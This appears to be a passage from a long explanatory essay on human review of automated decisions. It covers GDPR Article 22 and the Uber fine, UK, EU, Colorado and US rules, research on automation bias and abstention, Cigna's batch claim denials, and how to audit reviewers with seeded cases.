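Some people who now give up could appeal with help from a language model. A patient can paste in a denial letter, ask what it means and get a draft appeal within seconds. This should help most where the obstacle is writing the letter or finding the rule, but it won't supply missing evidence, such as proof of who controls a joint account.

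AI tools that help patients and doctors appeal could also overwhelm reviewers. KFF mentions these tools but gives no figures on their use. Appeals in Medicare Advantage had not surged by 2024, when people appealed 11.5% of denials, compared with 11.7% in 2023. The 2025 reports can't show whether this has changed, because insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals.

Platforms already penalize overuse of appeals. In Maynard's tally, they suspended far more people for unfounded appeals than for unfounded reports about other users' posts. A benefits office could hardly do the same to an applicant who has no other income, so it would have to find more reviewers or review fewer cases elsewhere.

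The office keeps 100 reviews a month for appeals and audits. If audits take half, it can handle 50 appeals. If AI help raised the number of appeals to 200, the office could take the extra 150 reviews from the ordinary cases that the software passes on because of low confidence. The model is wrong in 20% of those cases, so 30 more errors would go uncorrected. The switch would reduce errors overall only if more than 20% of the additional appeals were justified. Success rates in Medicare Advantage and on European platforms are both above 20%, but they come from people who appealed mostly without AI help, and making appeals easier may well bring in more weak ones.

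## When the law requires human review

An office that is short of reviewers can stop answering appeals unless a law requires it to continue. Several laws now give people some right to have a person review an automated decision. They differ in which decisions they cover, what triggers a review, what the reviewer must be able to do, how soon an answer is due and who is exempt. The trigger matters most, since some laws apply only when software makes the decision alone and others apply whenever software influences it.

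### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorizes it, or she has explicitly consented. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, she can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

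A benefits office would normally rely on a law instead. Article 22 requires that law to contain suitable safeguards but doesn't list them, so an applicant's right to a human reviewer depends largely on what her national parliament wrote.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 22 broadly. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only an outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the result. Otherwise the applicant would have been stuck, because SCHUFA said it had decided nothing and the bank couldn't explain the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes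 it.

In February 2025, the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor credit risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used the data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and Huang and Grote warn that a company could choose a convenient one. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

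### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that this was the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. The largest was Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023.

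The case began in France in 2020, when a human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. It investigated events between 2018 and 2022.

Uber's software monitored how people drove and how customers rated them, and it suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud. Sterling gives the examples of drivers who seemed to take needless detours to raise the fare, or to accept trips they didn't intend to complete. Low ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ratings to permanent removal, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human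 intervention" in these decisions. A suspended driver immediately lost all income from Uber.

Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it never permanently removed a driver suspected of fraud without human review. That is compatible with the regulator's findings on fraud, which concern temporary suspensions. But Uber contradicts the regulator on ratings, since it says it has never automated a permanent removal for any reason. It also points out that drivers could dispute a suspension.

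That last defense raises the main legal question of whether a person must review a case before the decision takes effect or only afterward. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, answered it in a statement quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026): "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Under Article 22, a chance to object afterward is a safeguard for automated decisions that already fall under an exception, and it doesn't make other automated decisions lawful.

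Uber calls the fine disproportionate because so few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count covers one year of a five-year period and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud, a number the authority hasn't published. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, is therefore misleading. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover. PPC Land calculates that it equals about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion, and the legal maximum is 4%.

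Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The outcome is hard to predict. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, almost 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026. A court might also treat an hour-long suspension differently from a month-long one, because Article 22 covers only decisions with significant effects.

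The offense was leaving the decision to software, whether or not the software was right, so the authority didn't have to show that any driver was innocent. The software may well have mistaken a detour around a closed road for cheating, but we can't infer from the fine how often this happened.

### The UK's version

Since February 5, 2026, the UK has taken a more permissive approach. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in the UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the UK GDPR. An organization can now make most significant decisions by software alone if it tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If these rules had applied to Uber, a suspension followed by human review on request might have been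 lawful.

The stricter approach still applies to sensitive information, such as data about health. Software can decide a case using such data without human involvement only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law calls for it and there is a substantial public interest. A claim for income support based on illness would usually involve such data.

A decision is solely automated under the new articles if there is "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase Parliament did not define. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), published as a draft in March, says that a person should understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the relevant data, and have the authority and discretion to change the decision. This review should happen for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks don't count, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement.

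The draft is less helpful on simple rules. If a shop programs its till to reject certain payment cards, the ICO considers that a human made the decision in advance, so the safeguards don't apply. The same guidance treats automated benefit decisions based on profiling as covered, but an office whose software only compared savings with a fixed limit could try to argue that it was like the shop. If the argument succeeded, the woman with the joint account would have no right to human intervention under these articles, even though hers is the kind of case a simple rule gets wrong.

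Ministers can settle such arguments by regulation, with Parliament's approval. Article 22D lets them specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement and when a review must happen. They could set a deadline or let a quick signature count as involvement.

### The AI Act and platform workers

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of AI systems, including "high-risk" systems used in decisions about benefits, credit, jobs and education. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't give an applicant a right to have that person review her case. Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that harms her, but not a right to a new decision.

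The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 in a package of changes that received final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps much stronger rights. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can also ask for a review of important decisions that software made or supported, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The directive also protects the employees who oversee the software from punishment for overriding it.

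Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. For platforms like Uber, the appeal over Article 22 therefore mainly concerns past conduct. Even if Uber wins, the directive doesn't allow software alone to suspend drivers.

### Colorado's definition of meaningful review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. A person gains rights if software "materially influenced" a decision that went against her, meaning its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. A score a caseworker relied on would count even if the caseworker made the final decision.

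The organization has 30 days after the decision to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the software played. If she asks, it has to tell her how to correct her data and give her an opportunity for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
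- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, main factors, types of input and material limitations.

This is more demanding than the European texts. The requirement to consider primary evidence means that a reviewer at the benefits office would have to look at the payslips, not just reread the score. The ban on defaulting to the output directly addresses automation bias, although it will be hard to prove what a reviewer was thinking. The definition doesn't say how much time a reviewer must have, so she could have the authority, training and evidence to reach a different result but only four minutes to do it.

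The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado's earlier AI law, which this one replaces, required human review of appeals where "technically feasible". The new wording could let companies refuse a review because of its cost. If a review costs $50 and a lender expects to earn $30 from the loan, the lender could argue that the review is commercially unreasonable, even though the applicant might lose far more than $50 without it.

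The exemptions are broad too. Most health care providers and health insurers fall outside the main rules, except in their role as employers, and insurers can comply through a separate state law. The act also exempts technology for fraud prevention, including identity verification. This exemption probably covers both the smartphone identity checks that kept people in Colorado from getting unemployment benefits and Uber's fraud suspensions.

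It isn't clear that the act would bind a state benefits office. It lists public benefits among the covered decisions but imposes its duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", without specifying whether that includes a public agency.

Only the state attorney general can enforce these rights. An organization usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, and the act gives people no new right to sue. The Colorado General Assembly provided $46,190 for the first year of implementation, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general has until January 1, 2027, to adopt rules on notices and human review, which could clarify what "commercially reasonable" means.

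### California and US federal agencies

California's privacy agency has rules on automated decisions that take effect in January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. A business must let people opt out of the technology unless it lets them appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

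The state's legislature has tried to do more for workers. SB 7 would have banned employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss someone. It would also have required a human reviewer to gather other evidence when an employer relied mainly on software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. SB 947, introduced in 2026, has the same general aim.

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget replaced its 2024 memo on US federal agencies' use of AI. The new memo covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must offer timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but an agency's chief AI officer can waive this requirement. The new memo omits the 2024 version's general right to opt out where practicable. The memo is an instruction to agencies, so a person whom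 an agency ignores would need to sue under some other law.

| Rule | What triggers human involvement | What the human must be able to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision by software alone | Intervene (not defined further) | One month to respond to a request, or three in complex cases |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same, plus a request | Intervene (not defined further) | None in these articles |
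| AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk system | Understand, disregard, reverse or stop it | None for individual cases |
| Platform Work Directive | A worker's request, or any account suspension | Override the software | Two weeks to answer a request |
| Colorado | A request after an adverse decision that software influenced | Weigh primary evidence and override | None for the review |
| California privacy rules | An opt-out, or an appeal in its place | Interpret the output and change the decision | 15 business days to act on an opt-out |
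| US federal memo | A harmful decision based mainly on AI | Review the decision | "Timely" |

### The nominal reviewer

Rights that depend on a decision being "solely" automated have an obvious weakness. An organization can remove them by adding a person.

Where people have a right to human review only of solely automated decisions, a cursory human check can remove that right. For example, one benefits office might let software decide all 10,000 applications, so everyone it refuses can ask for a person to review the decision. Another might have a caseworker spend 3.6 minutes on each application and nearly always accept the software's answer. If her signature counts as human involvement, nobody the second office refuses has a right to human review, even though her check is no substitute for one.

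Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision by the British intelligence services counts as entirely automated only if the process gives a human no opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. The rule for entirely automated decisions therefore doesn't apply if a human had that opportunity, even if they never used it.

Regulators and courts have tried to close the gap for everyone else. The test in the SCHUFA judgment is how strongly the final decision depends on the score. The ICO looks at what the person actually does in each case and advises organizations to keep a record of it. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority proposed in a 2025 consultation on human intervention that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and use it when warranted. The second office would probably count as making automated decisions under any of these tests.

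But someone first has to find out how the case was reviewed. The applicant sees only a letter with a caseworker's name on it, so she can't tell whether the caseworker spent an hour on her file or a few seconds. Even at Uber, where the regulator found no human involvement at all, the fine came six years after the complaint. Proving that a human was present but ineffective would have been harder.

Laws that apply whenever software influences a decision avoid most of this problem. Under Colorado's law or the Platform Work Directive, an applicant can ask for a review without proving that the caseworker simply approved the software's output. Another solution is to require review whether a person or an algorithm made the original decision, as Medicare Advantage does with its automatic outside review. Such a rule should be easier to enforce, since it is much easier to prove that an office denied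 a claim than to prove how it reached the decision.

### The case for lighter rules

Requiring a person to approve decisions before they take effect can create a large backlog. Suppose the benefits office refuses 3,000 applications a month and its team can review 600. The backlog would grow by 2,400 cases a month, and people with good claims would wait behind people with hopeless ones. The office could instead review only the refusals that applicants contest. If they contested 11.5% of them, as patients did in Medicare Advantage in 2024, the team would have 345 reviews a month, which it could handle.

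Article 22 can also seem too strict when a person could make the same decision as a machine, only more slowly. A bank employee could decide almost any loan, so a literal reader might conclude that automation is never "necessary" for the contract. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle this question as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions. A company could rely on software alone even if a person could make the decision.

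Businesses have generally supported lighter data rules. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, complains that the omnibus has gone in "completely the wrong direction" as governments retreat from simplifying the GDPR. In California, Newsom objected that SB 7 would have burdened businesses using even harmless tools. This concern has some merit, because a rule that treats scheduling software as strictly as dismissals will use up reviewers who could do more good elsewhere.

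The main problem with waiting for people to object is that many don't, some because they don't know they can. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents didn't know about their right to human intervention, PPC Land reports. A later review also can't undo every harm, since a driver may have missed a rent payment by the time Uber restores the account.

These arguments support different rules for different decisions. Review on request is reasonable for a refused phone contract, because the customer can try another company the same day. It is much less reasonable when software cuts off someone's only income. In that case, a person should review the decision before it takes effect, and the organization should bear the burden of any delay.

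The Commission's change to Article 22 may not survive. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights group EDRi, found that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop it. In June, a joint draft from two European Parliament committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

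The member states agreed on their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, and that negotiations between the two will begin only then. The present Article 22 continues to apply until a new law takes effect.

### No trigger for unfamiliar cases

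None of these laws requires an organization to send a case to a human reviewer just because it differs from the cases the system was built for. Whether they require review depends on how significant the decision is, how much of it was automated, whether it went against the person and whether she asked for a review. An applicant with 156 payslips instead of 12 therefore gets no additional rights.

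Some provisions come close to requiring human review of cases a system was not built for. Colorado will require developers to tell their customers about a system's known limitations and when they should not use it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The US federal memo requires agencies to monitor for changes in the data or the context of use. These duties concern the system as a whole. They could lead an office to notice that its model does badly on people with foreign employers, but they don't require the office to stop the model from deciding the next such application. A duty to disclose known limitations also can't cover a kind of applicant nobody has thought of.

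An office can therefore obey every one of these laws without having an abstention mechanism. It could let the model decide all 200 unusual applications, get 80 of them wrong, and wait for complaints. The EDPS recommends but does not require that welfare systems detect applications that don't fit and pass them to a person.

Legislators would struggle to define an unfamiliar case in a statute, since even engineers disagree about how to measure unfamiliarity. They could more easily require an organization to have a method for detecting such cases, to test that method on groups the system is likely to misjudge, and to publish how many cases it sends to a person. The benefits office could meet that requirement with a novelty check, a few plain rules and a monthly audit.

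Such a duty should add to the existing triggers, not replace them. The software classifies the case of the woman with the joint account as ordinary, so a law that protected only unfamiliar cases would miss her. A right to review that begins when she is refused serves her better, provided the reviewer is willing to listen.

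## What makes a human review effective

A willing reviewer can still get a case wrong if the office shows him the wrong information or gives him no way to find out more. Suppose a caseworker is checking the refusal of the applicant with 156 payslips. The screen opens with "Refuse, 99.995% confidence", and her payslips are in an attachment. He may not read them, and if he does, he will be checking an answer he already has. If the screen showed the payslips first and hid the software's decision until he had made his own, he would have to add up her earnings and would probably see how little her three jobs pay.

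The reviewer may also need evidence that the software never had. Rereading the form won't help the woman with the joint account, because nothing on it is wrong. He would have to call her, and the office would have to let him accept proof that the form doesn't ask for, such as a letter from a lawyer or a women's refuge. The call might take ten minutes, but the letter could take a week to arrive.

Disagreeing with the software usually takes a reviewer more work than agreeing with it. If agreement takes one click and an override requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature, a caseworker whose managers track how many cases he closes has a reason to agree whenever he is in doubt.

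### Automation bias and anchoring

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. A caseworker makes a commission error if he refuses the applicant with 156 payslips while her payslips are open in front of him.

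Limited attention is one reason people rely too much on automated advice. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that this over-reliance comes from how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A caseworker who has seen the software get 50 files right in a row will look less closely at the next one. That is a sensible way to save time on ordinary files, but the caseworker may miss an unusual one.

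Anchoring works differently, in that people's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see, even when they try to adjust. A caseworker who would have put an applicant's chance of qualifying at 70% might say 40% after seeing the software's figure of 2%. This can happen even if he has read every page, so more time and evidence won't necessarily help. Hiding the figure until he has made his own estimate should help more.

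Language models also make review harder, because their fluent explanations make their answers more believable. Explanations don't reliably help people notice errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect.

To measure automation bias, researchers have to separate it from ordinary mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a method in which researchers record a person's own judgment, show them the system's output, and count how often a right judgment becomes a wrong one. Evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to the same paper, and the effect may depend on the task. So although reviewers need more time if they have to make phone calls, the extra time may not cure automation bias.

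Training doesn't eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished, which about 70% did. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

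A randomized trial with pathologists found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). This figure is low mainly because the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so the pathologists rarely had an error to adopt. In 12 observations, the harm met the study's strict definition of adopting an AI error, a rate of one for every ten wrong predictions. It would be unsafe to expect the same 0.6% from a benefits model that gets 40% of unusual cases wrong.

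### Call screeners in Allegheny County

The best-known evidence that reviewers can catch a system's errors comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 by predicted risk. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the tool labeled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

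For some time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and showed workers the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports displayed with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest.

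Later events suggest the workers were right to do so. When social workers visited the families in that score range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues can't prove why the workers did well, but they offer plausible reasons. The workers heard the call itself and had time to look up the correct records in a separate system. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The last reason should worry any office that has used software for years, because its newer staff may never have decided a case without it.

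However, workers still investigated most of the families that the tool had flagged by mistake, although what the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

### Telling a reviewer that the system abstained

When software passes a case to a person, the office has to decide what to tell them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested different choices by asking 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The study used 80 photographs, all ones on which a model had abstained. Participants saw some photographs with no message, some with a message that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, and some with both.

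People reviewing photographs that a model had deferred were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made them expect a hard photograph and concentrate. Seeing the model's prediction made them less accurate overall. It raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right, but lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong.

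This imbalance arose because the same photographs tended to be difficult for both people and the model, and people followed the model more when they were unsure of themselves. The model's wrong predictions therefore had the most influence on the photographs where people most needed to think for themselves. A benefits office could have the same problem if it sends a human reviewer the software's tentative answer along with a doubtful case.

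A more recent experiment shows that even telling people a model has abstained can mislead them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, described in case notes based on real records. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians first decided three cases without AI. Then about half saw all of an AI model's predictions, while the others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. The results below cover the conditions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

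| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention stopped the AI from causing unnecessary treatment, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong predictions. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% was not. Clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean this. They could also still see the AI's predictions for the other conditions, which may have distracted them from the one it had left out.

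The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and 2 points among those who had. Experience may therefore help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, and the researchers didn't test the difference for significance.

This is a problem for many estimates of how well abstention works, including the routing calculations for the benefits office, because they assume that people decide the cases software passes to them as well as they would if the software didn't exist. An office should measure its reviewers' accuracy on those cases, and would be wise to hide all the software's predictions about a case until the reviewer has decided it.

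### Experiments in hiring and benefits

Recruiters face the same risk when software ranks applicants for them. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people received recommendations from a racially biased AI. They chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time, while people without the AI chose candidates from each group equally often.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared manual searches, AI matching and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters searching manually produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation was associated with fairer lists. The study measured fairness, so it doesn't establish that the recruiters also found better workers.

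There is some evidence that human reviewers might not improve on an automated system's decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 study of 15 service companies in which managers who seemed to make more exceptions to the results of a job test ended up with worse hires on average. The power to overrule a system is useful only when the reviewer has information the system lacks.

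Evidence from benefits offices is thinner. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), which studies access to food assistance in the US, mentions a randomized trial that gave caseworkers a chatbot. The chatbot could help them answer factual questions when its own answers were accurate. That is encouraging for offices whose staff look up complicated rules, but reviewing a refusal involves more than answering questions about the rules.

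### Cigna's bulk denials

All of these experiments let people look at the case. At Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, doctors signed denials without opening the patient's file, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Software picked out claims that didn't match the list, and doctors rejected them in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to reject 50 at a time.

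Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken about 75 doctors working full time for those two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It pointed out that these reviews took place after patients had received care, so they affected only who paid. Two Cigna members have sued in California over the system, according to The Hospitalist.

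A real review was unlikely because it would have cost Cigna more than the denial saved. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. It also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

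Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna rejected his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had shown a deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no deficiency before the test. An independent reviewer approved the claim seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor evidently considered the case, since the denial letter gave specific reasons, but applied a condition that no patient with a first deficiency could meet.

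Careful reviewing can hurt a reviewer's career. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who worked as a medical director at Cigna. She says she kept finding mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, including one that listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Correcting that file prevented an almost certain denial. Cigna tracked how many minutes its doctors took, and Day says her bosses put her on a performance plan and warned her in 2020 that they might fire her if she didn't work faster.

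### Green's case against oversight rules

The Cigna doctors' signatures made the denials look like medical decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight often have this effect. Green sorted 41 policies into three groups: those that restrict solely automated decisions, those that preserve human discretion, and those that call for "meaningful" human involvement.

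Green's first objection is that people can't do what any of these policies requires. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they really were. US judges often overruled software, but mainly to detain defendants whom it had recommended for release, and they were harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same score. Green's second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes people feel safe about a bad system and shifts the blame for its errors from the agency's leaders to junior staff.

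Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its form of human oversight works, and win public approval before starting, rather than let software decide alone. If a system ignored something essential, the agency would have to fix it or stop using it.

The first objection is stronger for predictions than for decisions based on facts that a reviewer can verify. Many of Green's examples concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and nobody can know the answer on the day of the decision. Eligibility for benefits depends mostly on facts that a caseworker can check. The call workers in Allegheny County, whom Green acknowledges as an exception, also had facts to check. An office can't fix a form in advance for a circumstance nobody has thought of, so it will need some people who can depart from the form.

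Green is surely right that an agency should have to prove that its reviews work, because a law that only requires a reviewer to be present gives the agency no reason to check.

### Override rates and seeded cases

The easiest statistic to collect about reviewers is the override rate, the share of cases in which they replace the software's decision. A low rate can mean that the software makes few errors or that reviewers miss them, though some official guidance treats a very low rate as a sign that the process is really automated.

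Suppose two caseworkers each review 500 decisions and override 10 of them, a rate of 2%. To compare how well they catch errors, the office can mix seeded cases, which are prepared files with known answers, in with the real ones. Each caseworker gets 40 seeded cases in which the software's decision is wrong. Suppose for now that neither caseworker ever overrides a correct decision.

| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
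|---|---|---|
| Overrides in 500 real cases | 10 | 10 |
| Seeded errors corrected | 38 of 40 (95%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Estimated errors in the real cases | 10 / 0.95 ≈ 11 | 10 / 0.10 = 100 |
| Estimated errors missed | 1 | 90 |

Caseworker A found nearly all of the few errors in their pile, while Caseworker B, whose pile was full of errors, let 90 through.

In practice, reviewers also override some decisions that were right, so the office needs seeded cases of that kind too. Let o be the override rate on real cases, d the share of seeded errors a reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct seeded decisions he wrongly overrides. The software's error rate on the real cases, e, then follows from

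o = e × d + (1 − e) × f

e = (o − f) / (d − f)

If a reviewer overrides 12% of real cases, corrects 80% of the seeded errors and overrides 5% of the correct seeded decisions, the software's error rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%. In 500 cases, the software makes about 47 errors and the reviewer makes 60 overrides, of which 37 correct an error and 23 replace a right answer with a wrong one. The reviewer also misses 9 errors, so 32 decisions are wrong after the review, only about 15 fewer than before despite the 60 overrides.

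Forty seeded errors are enough to distinguish A from B but not to measure B's correction rate precisely. Correcting 4 out of 40 is consistent with a true correction rate of about 3% to 24%, so B's pile could contain anywhere from about 40 to more than 300 errors.

The seeded files also have to be as difficult as real ones. They should include unusual applicants, because a reviewer who catches a mistyped income may still miss a joint account. Reviewers must not be able to recognize the seeded files, and the office has to prevent the files from triggering real payments. The office could adapt them from errors found in its random audits. Spread over a year, 40 files per caseworker would be fewer than one a week.

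Seeded cases don't show why a reviewer misses errors. To find out, the office could ask him to decide some files before he sees the software's decision. If his first answer is right and he then switches to the software's wrong one, the problem is automation bias. If his first answer is wrong, he probably needs better training or better evidence.

### When the model is better than the person

Human fallback makes little sense if the person is worse at the job than the software, and in medicine this is now a serious objection. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians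 who could consult reference works. On common emergency cases, the system scored 80%, about 1.7 times the physicians' accuracy.

If a hospital gave complex cases like these to a generalist instead of the AI, many more patients would get the wrong diagnosis. The comparison applies less to a hospital that would use specialists, who normally handle such cases and weren't tested in the study, as 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the study used simulated cases and didn't measure what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

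But another study also supports the objection. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records of real emergency patients, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

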